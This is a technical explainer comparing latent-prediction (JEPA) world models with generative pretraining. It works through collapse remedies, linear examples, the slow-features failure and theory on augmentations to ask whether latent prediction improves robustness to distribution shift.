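# Latent prediction versus generative pretraining under distribution shift

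## What are latent prediction and generative pretraining, and what is a distribution shift?

A predictive model is a neural network that takes part of some data and estimates a missing part, such as the next frame of a video, the next word of a text, or a patch cut out of a photograph. The missing part is itself the correct answer, so developers can train these models on very large collections of raw text and video without labeling anything. This training stage is called pretraining. Generative pretraining measures the prediction error on the data themselves, pixel by pixel or word by word. Latent prediction compresses the missing part into a latent state, a vector of numbers usually much shorter than the original, and measures the error only between that vector and the predicted one.

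Much of the interest in latent prediction goes back to Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, who in 2022 proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns by latent prediction and never reconstructs its input. He argued that such a model can drop irrelevant detail, and advocates infer that it should therefore hold up better when conditions change. That inference is often confused with related claims. A model may tolerate noise that was present throughout its training data, tolerate conditions that its training data never contained, or score higher whether or not anything changes. Evidence for one of these doesn't settle the other two.

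### The two losses

Suppose a robot's camera records an image x, the robot carries out an action a, and the camera then records a new image x′. An encoder, written f, turns an image into a latent state f(x). A predictor, written g, takes that latent state and the action and outputs an estimate of the next latent state. Latent prediction adjusts both networks so as to make this quantity small:

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x′)‖²

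This is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the actual one. The encoder and predictor together form a world model, which predicts how an environment's state changes, usually given an action.

For example, the encoder in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes a frame of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and returns 192 numbers. To make a robot act, *LeWorldModel* also encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal's latent state. The search draws 300 random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, keeps the 30 that end nearest the goal, draws new sequences around those, and repeats. The usual score is the planning success rate, the share of episodes in which the chosen actions reach the goal.

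Generative pretraining needs a way to turn latent states back into data. In the simplest version, a decoder d turns the predicted latent state into an image, and the loss is the pixel error ‖d(g(f(x), a)) − x′‖². Every pixel counts equally in this loss, including those that show the wall behind the robot.

Pixel error has a familiar weakness. When several futures are possible, the guess with the smallest squared error is their average, which looks like a blur. Diffusion models avoid this with a different loss. The trainer mixes the true image x′ with random noise ε in a known proportion, and a network h, given the noisy image, the noise level and the context, estimates the noise. The loss is ‖ε − h‖². To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps, so that each run lands on one particular future. (Squared error between latent states averages over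 futures too. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, describe JEPA world models as deterministic and suggest that uncertain environments would call for a stochastic extension.)

For text, the loss is the next-token cross-entropy, −log p(next token | all tokens so far), where tokens are words or pieces of words. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. This loss also depends on every detail of the data, including the choice between two synonyms.

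### Collapse, and how to prevent it

Latent prediction can reach zero loss without learning anything about the images, because the target f(x′) comes from the network being trained, whereas the pixel loss has a fixed target x′. If the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the predictor can simply output that vector, and the latent state contains no information. This is called collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly identical latent states, from dimensional collapse, where the latent states vary but only within a small part of the available space. It also explains that reconstruction prevents collapse because a decoder can't recover the input from a latent state that has lost the information about it.

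The oldest remedy for collapse in the JEPA line keeps two copies of the encoder. The loss becomes ‖g(f(x), a) − f̄(x′)‖², where f̄ is the target encoder. Training does not adjust f̄ to reduce the loss (a "stopped gradient"). After each training step, the weights of f̄ move a small fraction of the way towards those of f, which makes them an exponential moving average (EMA) of f's weights. I-JEPA for images and V-JEPA for video both work this way. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so the method makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. Maes and colleagues note that theoretical understanding of the method remains limited, because in general it does not minimise any well-defined objective. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds that it gives no explicit control over how the latent states are distributed.

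A more direct approach penalises the symptoms. VICReg computes the standard deviation of each latent dimension across a batch and adds a penalty whenever it falls below a threshold, typically 1. A second penalty discourages covariance between dimensions, since otherwise they could all have the same value. PLDM, a world model that learns its encoder and predictor together, adds terms for change over time to these penalties, giving its loss seven terms and six adjustable weights. Maes and colleagues had to search 256 configurations of those weights to use it as a baseline. *EPM-JEPA* (2026) also uses a variance penalty, with a threshold of 0.75, but combines it with an EMA target and does not penalise covariance.

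SIGReg, a regulariser that Balestriero and LeCun introduced, prescribes the whole shape of the latent distribution. It projects a batch of latent states onto many random directions (1,024 in LeWorldModel), tests how far each one-dimensional projection departs from a standard bell curve, and averages the results into a penalty. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projection in every direction matches that curve, the distribution must be an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud of points with equal spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder gets a large penalty because each of its projections is a single point. LeWorldModel's loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times this penalty, with no second encoder or stopped gradient.

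*No Gaussian Required* (2026) criticises SIGReg for imposing the same global geometry in every environment. It proposes replacing SIGReg with an inverse task, in which the model identifies an action from the latent states before and after it. A constant encoder cannot beat chance at this task, so the task penalises collapse.

The simplest way to prevent collapse is not to train the encoder at all. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) freezes DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large image collection, and trains only a predictor of its features. The features cannot collapse because the prediction targets stay fixed. The drawback is that the latent state can contain only what DINOv2 extracts.

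All of this guards against an empty latent state but does not guarantee a useful one. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that the existing remedies mostly rely on global statistics such as variance and covariance, and that a latent state can score well on those while lacking the information that governs the dynamics. LeWorldModel is a mild example. Maes and colleagues tested its frozen latent states with linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a quantity from those states. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the probe recovered the gripper's position almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99 with the truth) but barely recovered its rotation angle (0.12, against 0.83 for DINO-WM). That angle may be irrelevant for pushing a cube, but it would matter for pouring from a jug. Dropping detail is the claimed advantage of latent prediction, but the loss alone cannot distinguish detail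 that a later task will need from nuisance variation, the variation in the input that does not matter for the task.

### Where a model runs and where its error is measured

Many models make predictions in latent space without learning by latent prediction. The standard example is the Dreamer series of agents, which predict the future entirely as a sequence of latent states. Terver and colleagues explain that a Dreamer agent's world model learns by reconstructing pixels and predicting rewards (numerical scores for doing the task well), along with a KL term that keeps the predicted latent distribution close to the one inferred from the actual image. The KL term is a form of latent prediction, but the reconstruction term still pushes the latent state to retain what the pixels show, whether or not it is relevant.

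Video generators are also hard to classify as latent or generative. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) reports that most of them, including Dreamer 4, first train an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder pair) to reconstruct frames, freeze it, and then train a dynamics model on its latent states. The dynamics loss is computed on latent states, but the reconstruction loss has already determined what those states contain. The reconstruction loss therefore matters more for arguments about irrelevant detail.

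Another group of models gets its training signal from the task. MuZero, a system for board games and Atari, trains its latent states solely to predict rewards, values (expected future rewards) and good moves. TD-MPC2, a system for continuous control, has been classified in two ways. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) groups it with MuZero as a model that keeps only information relevant to value, while Scardecchia and Yang list it among models that learn by predicting latent states. Both descriptions are right, because its loss includes terms for predicting value and for predicting latent states. Its results are therefore weak evidence about latent prediction alone.

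| Model or family | What shapes the encoder | Where the dynamics error falls |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Next-token cross-entropy | Tokens |
| Masked autoencoders | Pixel error on hidden patches of an image | No dynamics |
| Most video generators, Dreamer 4 | Reconstruction, in a separate autoencoder | Latent states of the frozen autoencoder |
| Dreamer, first three versions | Reconstruction and rewards, with a KL term | Pixels and rewards, partly latent states |
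| MuZero | Rewards, values and moves | Rewards, values and moves |
| TD-MPC2 | Rewards, values and latent prediction | Rewards, values and latent states |
| DINO-WM | DINOv2's earlier training on images | Features of the frozen encoder |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction on masked video, with an EMA target | Latent states (frozen encoder in the robot version) |
| PLDM | Latent prediction with variance and covariance penalties | Latent states |
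| LeWorldModel | Latent prediction with SIGReg | Latent states |

The two losses can also be combined. Scardecchia and Yang train autoencoders on a weighted sum, (1 − λ) times a reconstruction loss plus λ times a loss that relates the present to the future, and vary λ between 0 and 1.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is tested on. In a scene with a robot arm and a block, for example, the shift could be in the true state (where the arm and the block are), the camera that renders that state as an image, the laws of motion that determine how the state changes, or the policy, which is the rule that chose the actions in the training data. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

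An appearance shift changes only how a scene looks, such as when the block is red instead of grey, the light is dimmer, or someone has put up a poster. A shift in physical dynamics changes how objects move, for example because the block is heavier or the table is more slippery. This change may not be visible in any single frame. A shift in layout or task changes which scenes and goals come up. For example, Zhou and colleagues examine whether DINO-WM can handle new spatial layouts and arrangements of objects.

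A shift in behaviour policy is easier to overlook. An expert's recordings contain little besides neat pushes of the block towards its target, so a random policy will lead to states missing from the model's training data, even in the same room under the same lights. Planning can do this too, because the search proposes actions that no expert would have tried. A change of place usually causes several kinds of shift at once. Terver and colleagues train models on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms, and test them in Robocasa, a simulator of everyday tasks. If such a model fails, we cannot identify the cause from the failure alone.

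*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation platform built partly to test these kinds of shift separately. An experimenter can change one factor at a time, such as the colour of the block, the size of the agent, or mass and friction. This matters here because discarding visual detail helps mainly with changes in appearance. If the friction changes, the motion that the predictor has learned is wrong, and discarding detail in the encoder will not correct it.

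These shifts differ from noise that was present in training, although papers regularly present results on such noise as evidence of robustness. In a toy experiment on noise in training by Scardecchia and Yang, each observation has 102 numbers. Two are a signal that moves by exactly the amount of the action, and the other 100 are distractors drawn at random at every step. An encoder that learns by reconstruction has to spend its capacity on all 102 alike, so it recovers the signal only when the latent state is nearly as large as the observation. An encoder that learns from a temporal objective (a contrastive one, in which it must tell the true next latent state from false candidates) captures almost nothing but the signal. With a latent state of 100 numbers, its errors in reading the signal and in predicting the next latent state were two orders of magnitude lower than the reconstruction encoder's.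 An encoder trained on both objectives reconstructed nearly as well as one trained on reconstruction alone, and its next-latent error was almost 50 times lower.

That is a strong result about noise in training, but the test data contained the same kind of distractors as the training data. Suppose instead that the 100 distractors were zero throughout training and became random only at test time. An input that is always zero provides no learning signal for the weights attached to it, so they would stay at their random initial values (unless the trainer also shrinks unused weights, as many do). At test time, the distractors would affect the latent state through these weights, whichever loss was used. Latent prediction can learn to ignore a distraction that varied unpredictably during training, but it can't learn to ignore changes in a wall that was white in every training frame.

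### Why the choice of measure matters

A common measure of robustness to distribution shift is the relative drop, the fall in score as a percentage of the score without shift. If one model's success rate falls from 90% to 60% and another's falls from 60% to 50%, their relative drops are 33% and 17%, so the second model is more robust by this measure. But the first model would still be the better one to deploy under the shift, because it succeeds 60% of the time and the second only 50%. Comparing the relative increase in failures favors the second model even more strongly than the relative drop does, since the first model's failure rate quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while the second's rises by a quarter, from 40% to 50%.

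When Maes and colleagues changed the colour of the block in Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's planning success rate fell from 50.8% to 22.0%, a relative drop of 57%. DINO-WM's fell from 20.0% to 18.0%, a relative drop of 10%. LeWorldModel lost far more but still scored slightly higher after the change. The relative drop also depends on the baseline. In the same work's ordinary comparison without shift, LeWorldModel reaches 94% on Push-T, and measured from there the fall to 22.0% would be a drop of 77%. A useless model that scores 10 under all conditions has a relative drop of zero.

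Effective robustness is an attempt to deal with this. The idea is to ask how well a model does under shift compared with what its unshifted score would lead one to expect. An evaluator tests many reference models with and without the shift, fits a curve β that predicts the shifted score from the unshifted one, and then computes, for the model of interest,

effective robustness = shifted score − β(unshifted score)

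Suppose the reference models show that a score of 90 normally goes with 65 under shift, and a score of 60 with 40. The model that fell from 90 to 60 then has an effective robustness of −5, and the one that fell from 60 to 50 has +10. The second model has some property the first lacks that protects it beyond its general quality, but it is still the worse model to deploy. To show that latent prediction improves robustness in particular, and doesn't just produce better models, its advocates need to find positive effective robustness.

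The curve is difficult to fit because it requires many reference models tested on the same task and the same shift. A different set of reference models can give a different β and even change the sign of the result. Image classification has plenty of models, but a paper on world models may compare only three or four, which is too few to fit a reliable curve.

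## Why might predicting latent states make a model more robust?

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed JEPA as part of an answer to how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do. According to Temple University lecture slides on the paper, JEPA's main advantage is that it does not have to predict every detail of the future. A Meta AI post on the proposal gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but does not need to predict the position of every leaf on the roadside trees. LeCun's 2022 slides for a summer school at Les Houches explain that JEPA can ignore such details because its encoder can be invariant to them, giving the same latent state to many futures that differ only in irrelevant ways.

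He still makes the same case. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, contrasts JEPAs, which can ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details, with generative architectures, which must predict everything in the data. As an argument for robustness, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Much of what a camera or other sensor records is unpredictable or irrelevant.
2. A loss on the data makes the model spend capacity on that detail.
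3. A loss on latent states lets the encoder drop it.
4. Detail that the encoder has dropped cannot mislead the model when it changes.

LeCun states the first three steps himself. In the Brown slides, he promises systems that can accomplish new tasks without prior training, but he does not claim that a latent state will survive a change of lighting or scenery. His argument needs that last step to apply to distribution shift.

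### Unpredictable detail and irrelevant detail

The claim about sensor data is the easiest to accept. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun gives two reasons for it: sensors are noisy, and they measure only part of the system. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are finitely many words, but he says that nobody knows how to do this for every possible next video frame. His model for what to do instead is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule. (Whether generating pixels is as hopeless as he suggests is a separate dispute. animajumdar, in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, expects video models to remain the dominant kind of world model in robotics for the next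 two to three years.)

But "unpredictable or irrelevant" covers two different properties. The colour of a parked car is perfectly predictable from one frame to the next but usually irrelevant to the driver. A traffic light matters to the driver even though it may be hard to predict. A prediction loss depends on what is predictable and contains no term for what is relevant, unless someone adds rewards or other information about the task. Kim states as a formal proposition that a latent state can contain everything needed to predict future observations and still merge situations that call for different actions. So the argument holds only if the irrelevant details are mostly the ones that are hard to predict.

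### A linear example

We can check the two steps about capacity by hand in a small case. Suppose each video frame is a list of independent components with mean zero. Component i has variance σᵢ² and correlation ρᵢ between consecutive frames. The encoder is linear and outputs a single number, z, so it can't preserve all the components.

In next-frame pixel prediction, a linear decoder estimates the whole next frame from z. If z is component i, the best estimate of that component's next value is ρᵢ times its current value, which removes ρᵢ²σᵢ² from the squared error. The components are independent, so z doesn't help predict the others. If z mixes several components, it removes a weighted average of their values of ρ²σ², so no mixture can remove more error than the best single component. Pixel prediction therefore keeps the component with the largest ρ²σ².

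For latent prediction, we fix the variance of z at 1 to prevent collapse. The smallest possible prediction error is then 1 − r², where r is the correlation between z and its next value. For a single component, r is ρᵢ, and for a mixture it is a weighted average of the components' correlations. So latent prediction keeps the component with the largest correlation (all correlations here are zero or positive). A component's variance doesn't affect this choice, because the encoder can rescale any component to variance 1.

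Now let the components be an object's position, swaying trees and random flicker. The last row of the table is for a background that we will add shortly.

| Component | Variance | Correlation | Pixel error removed | Latent prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Swaying trees | 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Flicker | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Static background | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

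With pixel prediction, the encoder keeps the trees because doing so removes 25 units of error, while keeping the position would remove only 0.81. With latent prediction, it keeps the position, as LeCun's argument would lead us to expect, and nobody has to tell it that positions matter and trees don't.

Neither objective keeps the flicker, because knowing the flicker in this frame does not reduce the error on the next one. Flicker adds 100 to the pixel loss whatever the encoder does, and the decoder can do no better than predict the average. Flicker is a problem, however, for an encoder that has to reconstruct the same frame it was given. Keeping a component then removes its whole variance from the error, so trees and flicker tie at 100 and the encoder may keep either one. The reconstruction encoder in Scardecchia and Yang's experiment with 100 random distractors had this harder task, which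 helps to explain why it did so badly. For models that predict the next frame, the detail that takes up space in the latent state is bright, irrelevant and partly predictable, and completely unpredictable detail is less of a problem than is usually argued.

The example also depends heavily on its numbers. If the object were larger or brighter, so that its variance exceeded 31, pixel prediction would keep the position too. *Small Features Matter* describes the practical version of this problem: world models trained on pixel reconstruction may attend to irrelevant features at the expense of small but important ones. (Its remedy is to add a latent prediction loss to a Dreamer agent.)

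The difference between the two objectives also depends on the size of the latent state. If it holds two numbers, both objectives lead the encoder to keep the position and the trees, and the difference disappears. If it holds three, latent prediction has a disadvantage. The rule against collapse requires all three numbers to vary and be uncorrelated, and a linear encoder can satisfy it only by encoding the flicker, whereas encoding the flicker does not improve pixel prediction. A nonlinear encoder could use the third number for some function of the position instead, but the variance rule does not require this. So the argument about capacity applies when the latent state is too small for the scene. That is probably the normal situation for natural video, though it is something to check for a given model and dataset.

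### When the irrelevant part is the easiest to predict

The static background in the last row of the table stays the same throughout a video clip but differs between clips, as when each clip comes from a different room. Encoding it removes 100 units of pixel error, and its latent prediction error is zero. If the videos include this background, a one-number latent state keeps the background and loses the position under both objectives.

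Making the background fainter stops pixel prediction from keeping it but doesn't help latent prediction. If the background's variance were 0.01 instead of 100, pixel prediction would go back to keeping the trees, but latent prediction would still keep the background rather than the position, because 1 is greater than 0.9. An almost invisible watermark that stayed fixed through each clip would have the same effect.

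Sobal, LeCun and colleagues (2022) found this problem in trained networks in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Their 28-by-28-pixel videos show a blurred dot moving within a square. Each clip has 17 frames, and the model receives the 16 actions that move the dot. The background is a distractor, either random pixels or a photograph. In one condition it changes at every frame, and in the other it changes only between clips.

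The researchers trained two JEPAs on a million of these clips. One used VICReg's variance and covariance penalties to prevent collapse. The other used SimCLR, a contrastive loss that pulls the predicted latent state towards the true one and pushes it away from the latent states of other clips. For comparison, they trained a model with the same encoder and predictor to reconstruct the frames. They then froze each model and used it to predict the remaining latent states from the first frame and the actions. Finally, they trained a linear probe to read the dot's location from these predictions.

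When the distractor changed at every frame, all the methods worked well, but reconstruction had to be retuned for the noise. Without retuning, it did much worse on changing random pixels, whereas the JEPAs coped with higher levels of changing noise. These results support the claim that a latent loss can drop unpredictable detail, and they are consistent with the linear example, in which next-frame pixel prediction doesn't keep flicker either. *VJEPA* (2026), which presents a probabilistic version of JEPA, also reports filtering out high-variance distractors in a noisy environment.

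Both JEPAs failed with the fixed distractor, even though the researchers tried 100 random settings for each type and level of noise. Reconstruction still worked well as long as the brightest distractor pixel was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

The paper also explains how a JEPA can reach zero loss without encoding the dot. Suppose the encoder copies noise values from the background into the latent state and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction error is zero because the background doesn't move. The two penalties meant to detect collapse can also be zero. The noise differs between clips, so the variance penalty is zero once the copied values are spread widely enough, and the noise values are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is zero too. The paper shows that SimCLR's loss has the same weakness when each clip is pushed away from a very large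 number of others.

The reported numbers come from a related test with three dots, each in its own colour channel. The actions control the first dot, the second moves at random, and the third stays still during a clip. The table gives the error in locating each dot in a square with sides of length 1. A supervised model, trained on the true locations, shows roughly how low the error could be.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
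|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPAs located the stationary dot but mostly missed the one that the actions controlled. The VICReg model did no better at locating the controlled dot than a network with random weights. The reconstruction model located both dots.

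One might object that a JEPA's predictor should prevent this. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), which introduced V-JEPA, distinguishes such models from older "slow feature" methods by their predictor. The older methods encouraged neighbouring frames to have nearly the same latent state, whereas a predictor allows the state to change if the change is predictable. The controlled dot's movement is completely predictable from its position and the action, so if the linear example had included actions, the dot's position would have been as predictable as the background.

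The failure probably occurred because the background contains much more information to encode than the dot. In the distractor experiments, the latent state had 512 numbers that all had to vary independently. The random background had 784 independent pixels to fill them with, while the dot has only two coordinates. A latent state that included the dot would also have had zero loss, so the objective allowed encoding the dot but didn't favor it. This is a problem for LeCun's own description of the goal, which is to keep as much information about the input as possible so long as it remains predictable, because a detailed, unchanging background fits that description very well.

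The test clips contained the same kinds of distractor as the training clips, so these results don't measure distribution shift. The researchers also caution that the dataset is a toy and that they tried only two ways to prevent collapse. They suspect that the problem extends to real video, and suggest that a JEPA trained on dash-cam footage might learn the easily predictable patterns of the clouds and neglect the traffic. Such a model would drop fluttering leaves more easily than drifting clouds.

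### Replies to the slow-features problem

More recent work suggests that the problem persists in methods newer than VICReg. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) summarises several examples. Karmann and colleagues found that a JEPA world model encoded the slowly changing score in Pong but suppressed the ball. Enigma Team added a small pattern to a model's observations. When the pattern stayed fixed within each sequence, it took up most of the latent state, much as the faint background does in the linear example. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call "physical representation laziness", which occurs even when SIGReg has prevented collapse. They noticed it particularly in highly dynamic environments.

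As one remedy, Sobal and colleagues suggested giving the model the differences between frames, or a map of how each pixel moves, to remove a static background from the input. But this would also remove the useful parts of the background, and some fixed noise might remain. They thought it more promising to build a hierarchy of models, or to add a constraint that stops the latent state from staying constant over time.

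Another approach uses actions to work out what matters. Inverse dynamics, the action-identifying task that *No Gaussian Required* uses against collapse, gave an error of 0.035 on the controlled dot. Its error on the stationary dot was 0.272, no better than an untrained network's, because a dot that never moves gives no information about which action the agent took. This is a problem if the stationary dot is the goal rather than clutter. *CF-JEPA* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by adding inverse dynamics losses to LeWorldModel and dividing the latent state into two parts, one that depends on the actions and one that doesn't. Across four simulated tasks, it did about as well as the baselines under normal conditions and better than them with distractors, where it was the only model tested that didn't collapse. However, the experiments used only one family of distractors, and the method assumes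 that the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, which a person working next to the robot would violate.

*Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with JEPAs* (2026) starts from pretrained image encoders such as DINOv2 and learns a further representation using bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same immediate rewards and lead to equivalent states afterwards. Two rooms that differ only in their wallpaper would count as the same state. This directly addresses which details are relevant to the task, but it requires rewards during training, and much of the appeal of latent prediction was that it could learn from raw video before anyone had chosen a task.

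Levy and colleagues offer a different kind of reply. They argue that it is a mistake to rank features one at a time, as the linear example does, because a feature that is itself unpredictable may help to predict something else. On their account, an ideally trained JEPA selects the set of features S that maximises

I(Y_t(S); Y_{t+1}(S))

where Y_t(S) stands for the values of those features at time t, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The choice is among sets that fit the distribution imposed by the anti-collapse rule.

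Suppose that a traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist rides at the next step if and only if the light is green now. The light's current colour doesn't help predict its next colour. The cyclist's current behaviour doesn't help predict the cyclist's next move, which depends on a newly randomised light. Each feature therefore scores 0 bits on its own, but together they score 1 bit, because the current light determines the cyclist's next move. Ranking features individually would discard both, while ranking sets of features may keep them.

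To test this, Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs, with latent states of three numbers, on collages of two photographs and a two-valued light. One photograph was replaced at each step, and they varied how often the light determined which one was replaced. The light always changed at random, but probes could read it from the latent state more accurately as it became more useful for predicting the photographs. In another experiment with two pairs of photographs, strengthening the predictive link within one pair made the other pair harder to read from the latent state, although that pair had not changed.

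When features evolve independently, this account is consistent with the linear example, so it explains the results of Sobal and colleagues without removing the problem. It also implies that latent prediction can keep an important but unpredictable feature because of what that feature predicts, contrary to the claim that it drops whatever is unpredictable. Nuisance variation can survive in the same way. For example, if wind moves both a background flag and the trees, the flag and trees each help predict how the other moves, which helps keep both in the latent state. The experiments use artificial images and test only the direction of these effects, so they don't measure how large the effects are in natural video.

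When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph of a pair, both photographs became easier to read from the model's representation, even though the model never had to reconstruct the second. They used a single training run per setting. A small amount of reconstruction, aimed at the right target, may therefore help a JEPA keep information that its own loss would have left out.

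### From old nuisances to new ones

Suppose that everything has gone well and the encoder has learned to ignore the trees. What happens when the scenery changes?

If the only change is that the trees sway harder, z stays the same, because the linear encoder gives the trees a weight of zero. If the encoder had kept the trees, a rise in their variance from 100 to 10,000 would make its latent state swing ten times as widely. Here, dropping the trees does prevent them from misleading the model, so latent prediction has an advantage under this distribution shift. A nonlinear encoder offers a weaker guarantee, because it may ignore swaying as strong as that in the training data but respond to stronger swaying.

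A wall that was white in every training frame is a harder case. If the latent state is z = position + w × colour, training can leave w at an arbitrary value because the colour never varied. If w is 0.5 and the colour changes by 4 units, z moves by 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the position. The planner then acts as though the object were somewhere else. The last step of the argument doesn't cover this case because the encoder never learned to ignore the colour.

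An encoder can also rely on a nuisance variable that correlates with the relevant one. If an object's shadow always moved with it during training, the encoder could locate the object from the shadow alone without any increase in its loss. The location would then be wrong when the lighting changed. Latent prediction does not favor encoding the object over its shadow, because both are equally predictable.

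Detail that a model has dropped can't mislead it, but a distribution shift may make that detail useful. LeCun describes the ideal gas law as assuming that molecules rarely collide. That assumption fails when the gas is compressed enough, and a model that had discarded everything about individual molecules would have no way to correct its prediction.

The argument therefore needs another premise to establish robustness under new conditions: the new nuisances must be similar enough to those in the training data for the encoder to ignore them too. This may often be true. An encoder that has learned to ignore a thousand wall colours will quite possibly ignore the next one. But much of the robustness would then come from the variety of the training data, which a generative model could also have used. The formal results in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin et al., 2024) and *Joint‑Embedding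 vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) concern which features each objective learns, so they bear more on the steps about capacity than on this premise.

Developers of image models often supply the variety by hand. They train the encoder to give matching latent states to two altered versions of a photograph, for example with different colours, so that it learns to ignore a property they have decided doesn't matter. Sobal and colleagues note that joint-embedding methods for images rely heavily on well-designed alterations like these, though they used none in their own experiments. Such an encoder may well hold up when colours change at test time, but its developers have to guess beforehand that colour will change.

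## What has been proved about the two objectives?

Developers call these deliberate alterations augmentations. In the most direct theoretical comparison of the two objectives, Van Assel and colleagues work out how closely the augmentations have to match the irrelevant variation in the data when the models are linear. In their set-up, each training example has d independent directions. The first k carry signal, which is everything a later task will need, and the other d − k carry only noise. The encoder outputs k numbers, so it can keep all of the signal if it uses none of them for noise.

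The noise is a fixed part of each example, like the background of a photograph. The trainer makes altered copies of the example, called augmentations, by adding random numbers to it. Part of this added variation imitates the noise. In a direction where the noise has variance λ, that part has variance α²λ, so a larger α means the augmentations are better aligned with the noise.

The first objective, joint embedding, trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same example similar latent states, while keeping the numbers in those states uncorrelated and at variance 1 across the dataset. This is the simplest form of latent prediction, with no predictor. The second objective, reconstruction, trains an encoder and decoder to restore the original example, including its noise, from an altered copy.

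### How well must the augmentations match the noise?

Both objectives amount to ranking the directions by a score and keeping the top k. If a direction has variance v in the data and the augmentations add variance a, the scores are:

- joint embedding: v / (v + a)
- reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

The joint-embedding score is the correlation between the two copies. The reconstruction score is how much keeping the direction reduces the squared error. The earlier linear example has a similar contrast, but with consecutive frames instead of altered copies.

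The encoder discards the noise if every noise direction scores lower than every signal direction. With unlimited data, that gives the thresholds that Van Assel and colleagues prove. Let b be the augmentation variance that falls on a noise direction anyway, without imitating the noise. Then the encoder drops that direction when

- joint embedding: α² > (1 − δ)/δ − b/λ
- reconstruction: α² > λ/η² − b/λ − 1

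Here δ is the smallest v/(v + a) among the signal directions, and η² is the smallest v²/(v + a). If there are several noise directions, the threshold is the highest that any of them requires. The requirement for reconstruction grows in proportion to the noise because of the term λ/η², whereas the requirement for joint embedding never exceeds (1 − δ)/δ.

Suppose there is one signal direction with variance 4, and the augmentations add variance 1 to the signal and 0.1 to the noise. Then δ = 4/5 = 0.8 and η² = 16/5 = 3.2.

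| Noise variance | α² needed for joint embedding | α² needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | None |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 3.99 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 30.2 |

At a noise variance of 16, joint embedding needs imitation noise with about half the standard deviation of the real noise, while reconstruction needs imitation noise with about twice that of the real noise. At a noise variance of 1, reconstruction needs no imitation noise because the signal is larger than the real noise. Joint embedding still needs some because the real noise is the same in both copies, as in the static background problem. Without imitation noise, the noise direction would have a correlation of 1/1.1 = 0.91, higher than the signal's 0.8, so the encoder would keep the noise.

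The two thresholds cross at a noise variance of η²/δ, which is 4 in this example. With a single signal direction, the crossover always equals the signal variance, because the augmentation terms cancel. If all the noise directions are weaker than the crossover, reconstruction has the lower threshold, and if all are stronger, joint embedding does. The corollary doesn't rank the two objectives when some are weaker and some are stronger.

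More data can't make up for poorly chosen augmentations under either objective, but it can in supervised learning. Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on labels learns to ignore the noise as the dataset grows, whatever the augmentations, because the same label appears with many different noise values. They checked these predictions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with added Gaussian noise of variance 10³ or 10⁶. Reconstruction still worked with poorly matched augmentations under the weaker noise but needed closely matched ones under the stronger noise.

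The recommendation to use joint embedding for most real-world data is based on the empirical premise that irrelevant features in such data are usually strong. The evidence given for it comes from experiments on corrupted ImageNet photographs, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

In this model, as with the swaying trees in the linear example, stronger noise at test time doesn't affect an encoder that meets its threshold, whichever objective trained it. An encoder that misses its threshold has kept a noise direction in place of a signal direction, so it is already missing information before the shift. No encoder keeps all the signal in training and then fails because the noise gets stronger. So although joint embedding can produce a better encoder here, it can't have positive effective robustness to stronger noise.

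The model also doesn't cover the wall that was white in every training frame, because it assumes that every noise direction varies in the training data. We can extend it slightly by setting v to 0, since the wall's colour never varies in the data. If the augmentations vary the colour, a is positive, so both scores are zero and both objectives drop the colour. If they don't, both scores are 0/0 and neither loss determines the colour's weight.

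### Why depth favors influential features

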